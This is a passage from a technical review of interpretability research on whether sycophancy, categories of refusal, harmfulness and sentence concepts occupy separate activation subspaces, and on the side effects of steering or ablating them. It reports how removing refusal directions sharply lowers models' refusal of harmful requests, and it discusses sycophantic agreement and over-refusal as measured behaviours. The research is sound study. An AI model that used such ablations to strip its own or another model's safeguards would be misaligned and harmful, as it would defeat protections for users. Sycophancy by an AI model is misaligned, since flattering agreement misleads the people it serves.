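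The evidence for separate directions from Vennemeyer et al. and Baez et al. all comes from the end of a reply. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked just before the reply. When they challenged correct answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the models switched to a wrong answer 42% and 43% of the time. They computed a difference-in-means direction between conversations where the model gave in and those where it did not.

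In a pilot with 52 conversations from 13 questions, this direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the conversations used to compute it, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the computation. A few examples in 1,536 dimensions can easily produce a direction that looks convincing but doesn't generalise. With the full sample, the best results on left-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The same method detected whether the user had pushed back at all with an AUROC of 1.0, so it could find a strong direction where one existed. Both models are very small, and a larger model might represent more clearly that it is about to give in.

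### Why one vector can still work

A single vector can increase or reduce "sycophancy", as earlier researchers found, even if its parts, such as agreement and praise, have orthogonal directions. Suppose agreement moves an activation by (1, 0) and praise moves it by (0, 1). A researcher collects sycophantic answers, three quarters containing only agreement and one quarter only praise, and compares them with answers containing neither. The difference in means is (0.75, 0.25), which has a cosine of 0.95 with agreement and 0.32 with praise, so adding it increases both behaviours and subtracting it reduces both.

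EleutherAI's *diff in means* proves a more general result, which Vennemeyer and colleagues use to explain the earlier successes. Let δ be the difference in means for some labels, which may be noisy or may mix several concepts. Take any linear predictor, with weights β, that predicts those labels better than a constant guess under a standard convex loss. Then

β · δ > 0

If this product were zero or negative, the predictor's average score would be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. The predictor could then do no better than a constant guess, by the same convexity argument as in the LEACE theorem. Adding δ therefore raises the score of every linear predictor that beats a constant guess, including the separate ones for agreement and praise in the example. The theorem guarantees the direction of the change but not its size, and it applies to linear predictors' scores rather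 than the model's eventual output.

A coarse vector also works if the kinds of sycophancy it covers share a direction. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma 2 9B to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Linear probes distinguished the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a classifier given only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. But the leading directions of the three subspaces were nearly parallel, and the subspaces differed in directions with less variance.

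The perfect score is weak evidence for three kinds of sycophancy, because each had its own system prompt, which a probe could recognise. Without those prompts, probes were still 96.7% accurate at separating three sets of situations designed to elicit the different motives, but differences in wording may have helped. The shared direction is more relevant to whether each kind has its own subspace, since it would let one vector affect all three.

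A coarse vector may also affect behaviour worth keeping. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this by presenting Llama 3 8B with both sides of each topic. The model often agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. In a one-sided test, this could look like a stable opinion. Buchan computed a vector by subtracting all agreeing answers from all disagreeing ones, whether or not the agreement was sycophantic. Adding it cut agreement on such topics by 89%, but also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

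The activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in fairly distinct subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same examples. Part of that difference may come from subject matter, since one group was mostly opinions and the other mostly facts. The vector projected about equally onto both subspaces, which is unsurprising because Buchan computed it from both kinds of agreement combined. Without the instruction to talk like a friend in the prompt, applying the same vector at lower strength reduced the model's agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

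## Do different kinds of refusal share a subspace?

An assistant may refuse a request because it is dangerous, sexually explicit or in breach of copyright, or because the model doesn't know the answer. Sharma and colleagues make the strongest case that different kinds of refusal share subspaces. They found that the subspaces for five categories of refusal overlapped far more than random subspaces, and that removing one category's subspace changed refusal in the other categories almost as much as in its own. But their measurements fit a shared decision to refuse better than they fit shared subspaces for the categories themselves. Other researchers have found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the refusal.

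### How to compare categories of refusal

Sharma and colleagues studied six post-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexually explicit, deceptive (such as phishing and scams) and other breaches of a platform's policy. Each request appears in two prompts. One tells the model to be as helpful as possible and comply, and the other tells it to follow safety policies strictly. The request's contrast vector is the last-token activation from the second prompt minus that from the first.

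A third prompt asks the model to answer according to safety policies, starting with "REFUSE" or "COMPLY". It provides the decision margin:

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY)

The margin is 0 when the two words are equally likely, and adding 4 to it multiplies the odds of refusing by about 55.

All five categories involve the same choice between two words, which could make their contrast vectors look alike. To remove this shared part, the researchers pooled and centred the contrast vectors from all categories, found their principal components, and projected out the two whose scores correlated most strongly with the margin. They call the span of these two components the decision subspace. They then took the two leading components of each category's remaining contrasts as that category's subspace, and calculated the overlap between categories.

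To test for side effects, they projected one category's subspace out of the activations at a single layer and measured how the margin changed on new requests from every category. They estimated these subspaces before taking out the decision subspace, so the subspaces differ somewhat from those in the overlap scores. The table gives averages over the last 12 layers, with changes in the margin as absolute values.

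| Model | Overlap before / after removing the decision subspace | Change in the same category | Change in other categories | Change from removing a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.83 / 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 / 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 / 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The side effects were more than 90% as large as the intended effects in all three models. Sharma and colleagues say that the shared decision inflates overlap, but removing it reduced overlap only in Llama. In Gemma and Mistral, overlap rose slightly.

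Selectivity also depends on the number of components removed. Eight layers before Gemma's output, removing one component per category changed the margin by 2.1 in the same category and 1.2 in the others. With two components the changes were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1. Some of the poor selectivity may therefore come from removing too many components.

The subspaces are also hard to estimate from 60 training requests per category. When the researchers resampled these requests and estimated each category's subspace again, the new estimates overlapped with the original at the same layer by an average of 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral. The average overlap between different categories was 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31, respectively. The two figures for Mistral are almost equal, so its overlap of 0.31 between categories could mean either that their subspaces partly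 differ or that they share one subspace and the estimates are noisy.

### Why the side effects are asymmetric

Although the overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, the side effects of removing them are not. The next table shows how removing a subspace changed the margin in Gemma, eight layers from the output. The last column gives the smallest angle between the removed subspace and the decision subspace.

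| Removed subspace | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Explicit | Policy | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 57° |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 | 37° |
| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 | 75° |
| Explicit | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 | 80° |
| Policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 | 49° |

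Removing the policy subspace made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests (−6.71), while removing the harmful subspace barely affected policy requests (−0.21). The deceptive and explicit subspaces overlapped the most (0.69). Removing the deceptive subspace lowered the margin for explicit requests by 7.55, but removing the explicit subspace raised the margin for deceptive requests by 1.03.

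Overlap alone therefore can't predict the size of an effect, or even its sign. Across all pairs of categories in the last 12 layers, the correlation between overlap and effect size was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral. When the decision subspace had four components instead of two, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.10 and −0.04.

Sharma and colleagues propose that closeness to the decision subspace explains the rest. On their account, removing one category's subspace affects another category only if the two share some of their representation, and the effect is large if the removed subspace also makes a small angle with the decision subspace. When they grouped the pairs by both measures, strong effects occurred mainly where overlap was high and the angle was small.

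Closeness to the decision subspace may matter, but the evidence is weak because the angles of individual categories fit this explanation poorly. In Gemma, the deceptive subspace is at 75 degrees to the decision subspace and has some of the largest effects, while the harmful subspace is closer and has the smallest. In Mistral, the deceptive subspace is the closest, at 35 degrees, but removing it changed the other categories' margins by only about 0.5 on average. Removing the explicit subspace, at 56 degrees, changed them by about 17. In several of the larger models in the paper's appendix, wider angles are associated with stronger effects.

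There is a simpler explanation for the asymmetry. Each row of the table is nearly constant, so the effect depends on which subspace the researchers removed and hardly at all on which requests they tested. Suppose the later layers read the margin from an activation h approximately as a weighted sum wᵀh. Removing a subspace subtracts the activation's projection onto it, UUᵀh, and so changes the margin by

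Δμ = −wᵀUUᵀh

The tested category enters this formula only through h, not through its own subspace. The test prompts all use the same template, so their activations at the last token probably have much in common. Removing a subspace that contains part of this common activation would shift every margin by a similar amount, whether or not the two categories' subspaces overlap. The small effect of removing a random plane is consistent with this, because such a plane contains only about 0.05% of an activation's squared length.

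### Existing datasets and sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight categories of harmful requests from existing datasets. Overlap was lower than on their own synthetic requests, averaging about 0.39 over all pairs in Llama, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.11 in Mistral at the same layer. The synthetic requests shared wording, which may have raised the original figures. Some side effects were still uniform across categories. For example, removing the subspace for sexual content lowered Gemma's margin by 3.7 to 4.2 in every category.

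They also applied the method to sycophantic agreement about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. Mathematics and science overlapped most in all three models (0.84 in Gemma, 0.56 in Llama and 0.67 in Mistral). On average, the four factual subjects overlapped more with each other (0.61, 0.45 and 0.43, in the same model order) than with opinions (0.37, 0.17 and 0.21). This agrees with Baez and colleagues' finding that Llama separates factual from opinion sycophancy more than Gemma does.

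As with refusal, less overlap did not mean smaller side effects. In Gemma, removing the opinion subspace lowered the margin for sycophancy by more than 7 in every factual subject. Removing the science subspace changed the margins in the other factual subjects by at most 0.25, even though it overlapped more with those subjects than the opinion subspace did.

### Different reasons to refuse

A model may also decline because it can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared such refusals with safety refusals using 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for an invented person's phone number, which the model can't know, and another for a real person's, which it shouldn't reveal. The other two are slightly edited versions of these prompts that the model can and should answer. The researchers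 kept only sets in which all six tested models refused the first two prompts and answered the others.

For each of two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction between refused and answerable prompts at the last token. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Since each kind of refusal had its own comparison prompts, this is good evidence of a shared direction. They also split each direction into a common part with a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and a specific part with a length of 0.32 to 0.39, but these lengths follow from the cosine, so they are not additional evidence.

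A probe trained on safety refusals was 80 to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. The second probe may have relied on a cue such as an invented name, which safety prompts don't contain. Good transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence that two behaviours have identical representations.

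Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals, requests for missing information and mistaken refusals of harmless prompts. The cosines between their difference-in-means directions in Gemma 2 9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with a few pairs close to orthogonal. The researchers conclude that the directions are distinct. But most of the directions start from the mean of the same harmless prompts. If that mean and the means for two unrelated kinds of refusal are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5. A cosine near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for either sharing or separation.

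*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) checks for this problem in Gemma 2 9B. It compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of requests labelled self-referential and finds an angle of 75 degrees between the two probe directions. A classifier trained directly on the two kinds of refusal, without any ordinary prompts, separated them perfectly. The two kinds therefore differ, but the check doesn't show how much they share, since the corners of an equilateral triangle are also easy to separate. The choice of estimator also matters, because the probe direction for harmful requests had a cosine of only 0.68 with the corresponding difference in means.

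When Joad and colleagues steered along their 11 directions, all of them increased refusal in much the same way, on harmless as well as harmful prompts. We would expect this from the cosines between the directions. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a step along one also moves an activation half as far along the other, and a larger step can make up the difference. The directions differed more in how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

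Removing directions showed the differences between kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the safety direction, refusals of most unsafe requests fell sharply, but the model still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. These refusals must depend partly on something other than the safety direction. *Over-refusal*, where a model rejects a harmless request, may also be more varied than refusal of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), it took more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in activations for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests.

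### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. It may also refuse a harmless request, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these mismatches to test whether a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal.

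In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn and start the assistant's, activations grouped mainly by whether the model refused. When a model accepted a harmful instruction, the activations usually fell in the harmful group at the first token and the accepted group at the second.

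Zhao and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each token. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.16, for GPT-OSS. These cosines alone are weak evidence, because activations at different tokens can differ for many reasons. Zhao and colleagues also computed both directions from mostly the same examples, which were harmful instructions the model refused and harmless ones it accepted.

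Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers added a question after each instruction, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the instruction could cause harm and "No" otherwise. With harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the instruction harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". With harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The two directions therefore have different effects, even though both can make a model refuse.

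Harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, but the two concepts are not independent. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction, though the effect was much weaker in the other two models. The harmfulness direction probably causes refusals because a model's judgement of harm is one of the inputs to its decision to refuse. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe this as relying on a concept without expressing it, since a model has to recognise harm to refuse, but doesn't have to produce anything harmful.

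Zhao and colleagues also computed the harmfulness and refusal directions for separate categories of risk. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. In the question test on instructions from this category, subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting the one for adult content did too, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time. This suggests that models represent the reasons for refusal partly separately but represent refusal itself in much the same way across categories, which would also explain the nearly constant rows in Sharma and colleagues' results.

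### Is there a single subspace for harm or safety?

Two other studies seem to rule out separate subspaces for different kinds of harm, or a distinct subspace for safety. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, from racial hate to employment scams. A single component accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors at every layer except the second-to-last.

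If the weight vectors are equally long, a single component can account for 95% only if their average cosine is about 0.95. The probes were therefore almost identical. But each was trained on just ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so they may all have picked up some difference in style between the two sources. That would explain why their mean accuracy fell from 90% on similar prompts to 65% on other datasets.

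Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were highly accurate too, so the model still had information about every kind of harm outside the removed directions. The single component therefore describes the first set of probes better than it describes the model.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared activations for mathematics problems with those for two sets of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen models. They measured how much the leading components of each set's activations overlapped. In some cases, a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. They concluded that there is no evidence for a distinct safety subspace.

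The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the leading components may not include the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts. The harmful sets also differ in subject and form, so a low overlap between them may be due to those differences rather than to harm.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in the model's weights. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then took the resulting weight changes and removed the main directions in which safety or alignment training had changed the model. Harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell, so these directions aren't specific to safety. This doesn't contradict the evidence for separate harmfulness and refusal directions, because those are directions in the activations rather than the weights.

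### Why the results disagree

Sharma and colleagues found side effects almost everywhere, while Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement with little effect on genuine agreement or praise. The results differ partly because the two groups divided behaviour differently. Sharma and colleagues divided sycophancy by subject. A model that agrees with a false claim about history does much the same thing when it agrees with one about science, so the two are unlikely to use entirely separate subspaces. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated agreement from praise, which are different actions.

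All five of Sharma and colleagues' refusal categories end in a choice between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY", and the margin measures only that choice. An edit that acts on the choice will affect every category, even if the model represents the reasons for refusing separately. Zhao and colleagues could distinguish harmfulness from refusal because the two lead to different words in their task.

The studies also measured different objects. Vennemeyer and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used difference-in-means directions, which Sharma and colleagues removed by centring their contrast vectors. A small example shows how much this can matter:

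| | Contrast vectors | Mean | Leading component after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | second axis |
| Category B | (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1) | (3, 0, 0) | third axis |
| Category C | (0, 1, 3) and (0, −1, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | second axis |

A and B have identical difference-in-means directions, but their leading components after centring are orthogonal. For A and C, the difference-in-means directions are orthogonal and the leading components are identical. Researchers using the same activations could therefore report that A and B share everything or nothing, depending on whether they compare difference-in-means directions or leading components.

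The same caution applies to the interventions, because removing a category's centred components may leave most of its difference-in-means direction in place. In the example, removing A's leading component would leave its mean contrast unchanged. The side effects that Sharma and colleagues report are good evidence that removing their chosen components is not selective, but they don't show that steering along a difference-in-means direction would have the same side effects.

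## Can a behaviour with its own subspace be changed without changing others?

Even if a behaviour has its own subspace, editing it may change other behaviours too. Mueller and colleagues tested this with simple properties of sentences instead of behaviours like refusal, because they could label every example exactly. Their features scored as well separated on most of the usual metrics, but steering the feature for one concept usually changed several others.

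### Four labelled concepts

The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other), which makes eleven concept values. The researchers could set the correlation between science and positive sentiment by oversampling sentences that have both. They analysed the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

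Linear probes found the concepts using labels, while sparse autoencoders looked for them without any. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's fixed direction by its value and adding the results. A ReLU autoencoder keeps the list sparse by penalising feature values, while a Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k largest. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of activations.

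Every type of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most features carried only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. A probe generally needed about ten features to read a concept nearly as well as it could from all of them. With the ReLU autoencoder, accuracy had not levelled off at 50 features. Mueller and colleagues expected from these scores that steering a feature might change its own concept too little but would not affect other concepts.

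### Independence and selectivity

For each concept value, the researchers chose the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its maximum on the training data. A probe on the model's last layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. (The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and adding 1 to it multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

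Let Sᵢⱼ be the size of the change in value j when one steers the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

independence of value i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ

Both sums leave out the other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news. Selectivity is high if a feature changes little besides its own value, and independence is high if other features barely change that value. The table gives mean scores, with the best case in brackets.

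| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
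| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 1 means the target changed as much as all the values of the other concepts put together. With seven to nine such values, a feature that changed everything equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The ReLU autoencoder scored 0.29 on Pythia, so a typical side effect was roughly 40 to 50% as large as the intended effect. The Top-K autoencoder scored 0.84, which brings that figure down to about 13 to 17%. Steering had side effects with every autoencoder, but their size depended heavily on the type of autoencoder.

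The scores also become stricter as researchers test more concepts, because each one adds to the sum. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared the change in their target only with the larger of two side effects, so their more favourable results for sycophancy are not directly comparable.

Correlated training data don't explain the side effects. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the Top-K autoencoder's selectivity fell in Pythia but rose in Gemma.

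### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interact. They call two features disjoint if steering both at once has the same effect as adding up their separate effects. In this invented example, the features are disjoint but still change each other's concepts:

| Steered feature | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +2 | +1 |
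| Positive sentiment | +4 | +5 |
| Both | +6 | +6 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two. Yet the sentiment feature changes science almost as much as it changes sentiment, so its selectivity is only 5/4 = 1.25. The science feature's selectivity is 2, but the independence of science is only 2/4 = 0.5, because the sentiment feature changes science more than the science feature does.

For the real features, the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. However, single features still changed several concepts.

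This is weak evidence that the features occupy separate subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues interpret it as support for that claim. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, the effects of any two edits add up, even when both edits use the same direction. The sparse shift autoencoders should produce this result automatically, because the researchers steered at the last layer, which is also the layer the probe reads. The test does show that interactions between features can't explain the side effects.

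Additive effects can also help someone change one concept alone. In the example, steering the science feature at 5/6 of its strength and the sentiment feature at −1/6 raises science by 1 and leaves sentiment unchanged, if effects also scale with strength. Combining features this way cancels only the side effects that someone has measured.

### Do the side effects appear in generated text?

The scores depend on a probe's output, and Mueller and colleagues published only a few examples of generated text. In one, steering Gemma towards science made it continue "Once upon a time," with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder. The probe was accurate on ordinary sentences and did no better than chance on concepts it wasn't trained for. But setting a feature to five times its usual maximum pushes activations far outside the range ordinary sentences produce, so the probe could register a change in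 sentiment that a reader of the text wouldn't notice.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects in the text that models generated. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B along difference-in-means directions for behaviours such as thoroughness and refusal. A separate model scored each response from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, 33 to 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was only 0.20 to 0.25 points, but random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Unwanted changes are therefore not just an artefact of probes.

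A single pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or terser, accounted for about 64% of the variance in these side effects. When the researchers removed this pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

Side effects could also depend on which of two behaviours was steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity and subspace overlap are symmetric, so they can't predict this difference. The best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit.

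Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how an edit travels through the model. From ordinary responses, they learned a matrix W that predicts activations four or five layers after the steered layer. They also trained a probe rⱼ for each behaviour at that later layer. The predicted effect of steering along vᵢ on behaviour j is

M̂ᵢⱼ = rⱼᵀWvᵢ

Swapping the behaviours changes both the steering vector and the probe, so the two predictions can have opposite signs. For the largest predicted side effects, the formula predicted the sign correctly in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. This supports the idea that later layers help determine what else an edit changes.

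Fine-tuning can create new side effects of steering. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never produced a second behaviour at any tested layer or strength, but the same kind of steering did produce it after fine-tuning. Each condition had only ten questions, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), suppressing refusal worsened sycophancy, but the size and pattern of side effects varied with the combination of method, model and behaviour. Evidence that a behaviour can be changed selectively in one model is therefore only weak evidence that it can be in another, or in the same model after further training.

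### One feature or many?

Mueller and colleagues steered one feature per concept, although their own scores showed that each concept took up many features. Suppose ten features each raise science by 1 and shift tense by 0.5, five towards the past and five towards the present. Steering any one of them has a side effect half as large as the intended effect, but steering all ten raises science by 10 and leaves tense unchanged. If all ten shifted tense the same way, using more of them wouldn't help. The experiment therefore shows that single features are often unselective, but not whether a concept's whole subspace would be.

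*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that using only the features with the highest statistical scores steers poorly. It proposes adding other features that the concept has split into, but it analyses how well steering works rather than what else steering changes.

The chosen feature may also have been the wrong kind. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to something in the text the model reads, from output features, which influence what it writes. To tell them apart, they pass a feature's direction through the model's output layer and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, weighted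 by its rank, when they steer the feature after a neutral prompt.

Few features in the Gemma 2 models had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. One input feature responded to the word "primary", but steering it weakly did nothing useful and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school". By contrast, steering an output feature for hair at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, keeping only features with high output scores raised the result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

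A feature that correlates with a concept in the input may be a poor choice for changing the output. To test this, Mueller and colleagues instead chose features by their estimated influence on the final probe's reading. This made the steering effects much larger but slightly lowered selectivity and independence. Choosing the wrong kind of feature may therefore explain weak steering, but it doesn't seem to explain the side effects.

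### Changing one fact about a city

The earlier *RAVEL* benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing its others. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, while Llama 2 7B reads "Paris is in the continent of", the researchers replace part of the activation at "Paris" with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. When they make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be French.

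The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final Disentangle score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

The table gives the results as percentages for entities and prompts that the methods had not seen.

| How the method chooses what to replace | New entities | New prompts |
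|---|---|---|
| Replaces the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace found by an adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Subspace trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained to change the target and spare the rest (multi-task DAS) | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score near 0 on Cause and near 100 on Iso, for a final score of about 50. The autoencoder did slightly worse than this baseline, and the probe did about as well. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace directly on the outcome of the replacement, but even its multi-task version scored only 10 to 16 points above the baseline.

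Huang and colleagues could change a city's language and continent separately, but not its country and language, or its latitude and longitude. All five methods that used labels had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably lies in the model rather than in one method. The attributes may still have separate subspaces. If the model infers a city's language from its country, changing the country will change the language even when the two have orthogonal directions. The same problem arises with harmfulness and refusal.

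Later papers have kept the basic test. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts it to compare sparse autoencoders, and *HyperDAS* (2025) uses it to evaluate a method meant to avoid searching every layer and token. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability, includes the questions about cities. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), half of the test pairs in that version concern the attribute being edited, so making no edit should again give the right answer about half the time.

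*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that replacing a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than replacing all of it. For example, if two activations differ by (3, −1) and the later layers respond with weights (1, 2), replacing everything changes the output by 3 − 2 = 1. Replacing only the first coordinate changes it by 3, because the −2 from the second coordinate is missing. Training a subspace on the outcome will favour such parts if it rewards large effects.

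Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at most sites they tested in several networks, intervening on a subspace found by DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than intervening on the whole activation. Most of this excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the whole activation's effect instead. Difference-in-means directions, which involve no such training, mostly had effects close to that of the whole activation. A high Cause score is therefore good evidence that a subspace can change an answer, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on it to the same extent.

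### Does the model need the direction?

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to change a behaviour. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary, in which case the behaviour should weaken. A direction can detect and steer a behaviour well even if removing it does not weaken the behaviour.

Suppose refusing moves an activation by (1, 0), and the refused requests in a dataset happen to be more formally worded, which moves their activations by (0, 3). The difference in means between refused and answered requests is then (1, 3). This direction separates the examples well, and adding it makes refusal more likely because it raises the first coordinate. But when the model refuses an informally worded request, the activation moves only by (1, 0). Removing the direction (1, 3) from that leaves (0.9, −0.3), which keeps 90% of the refusal signal.

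Similarly, at one layer of Gemma 2, the difference-in-means direction for refusal detected refusals in new examples and worked for steering, but removing it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. When the direction was recomputed after taking out the main direction of variation within each class, removing it lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. The first direction had evidently mixed refusal with something else, which its accuracy as a detector did not reveal.

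The necessity check can also mislead. If the model holds a second copy of the concept, or if later layers restore what the edit removed, the behaviour will survive even though the model normally uses the direction. Sharma and colleagues' results for refusal also show that an edit can remove a behaviour without being selective.

### Readable early in training

During pretraining, a concept can also become readable long before the model acts on it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. At each checkpoint, Xun trained probes on four narrow tasks and then steered the model along the probes' weights.

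The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at step 1,000 in every model. Steering, however, had no more effect than random directions of the same length in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. The only significant improvement was in the largest model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. The gap between probing and steering persisted in larger models. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar results, but with weaker effects.

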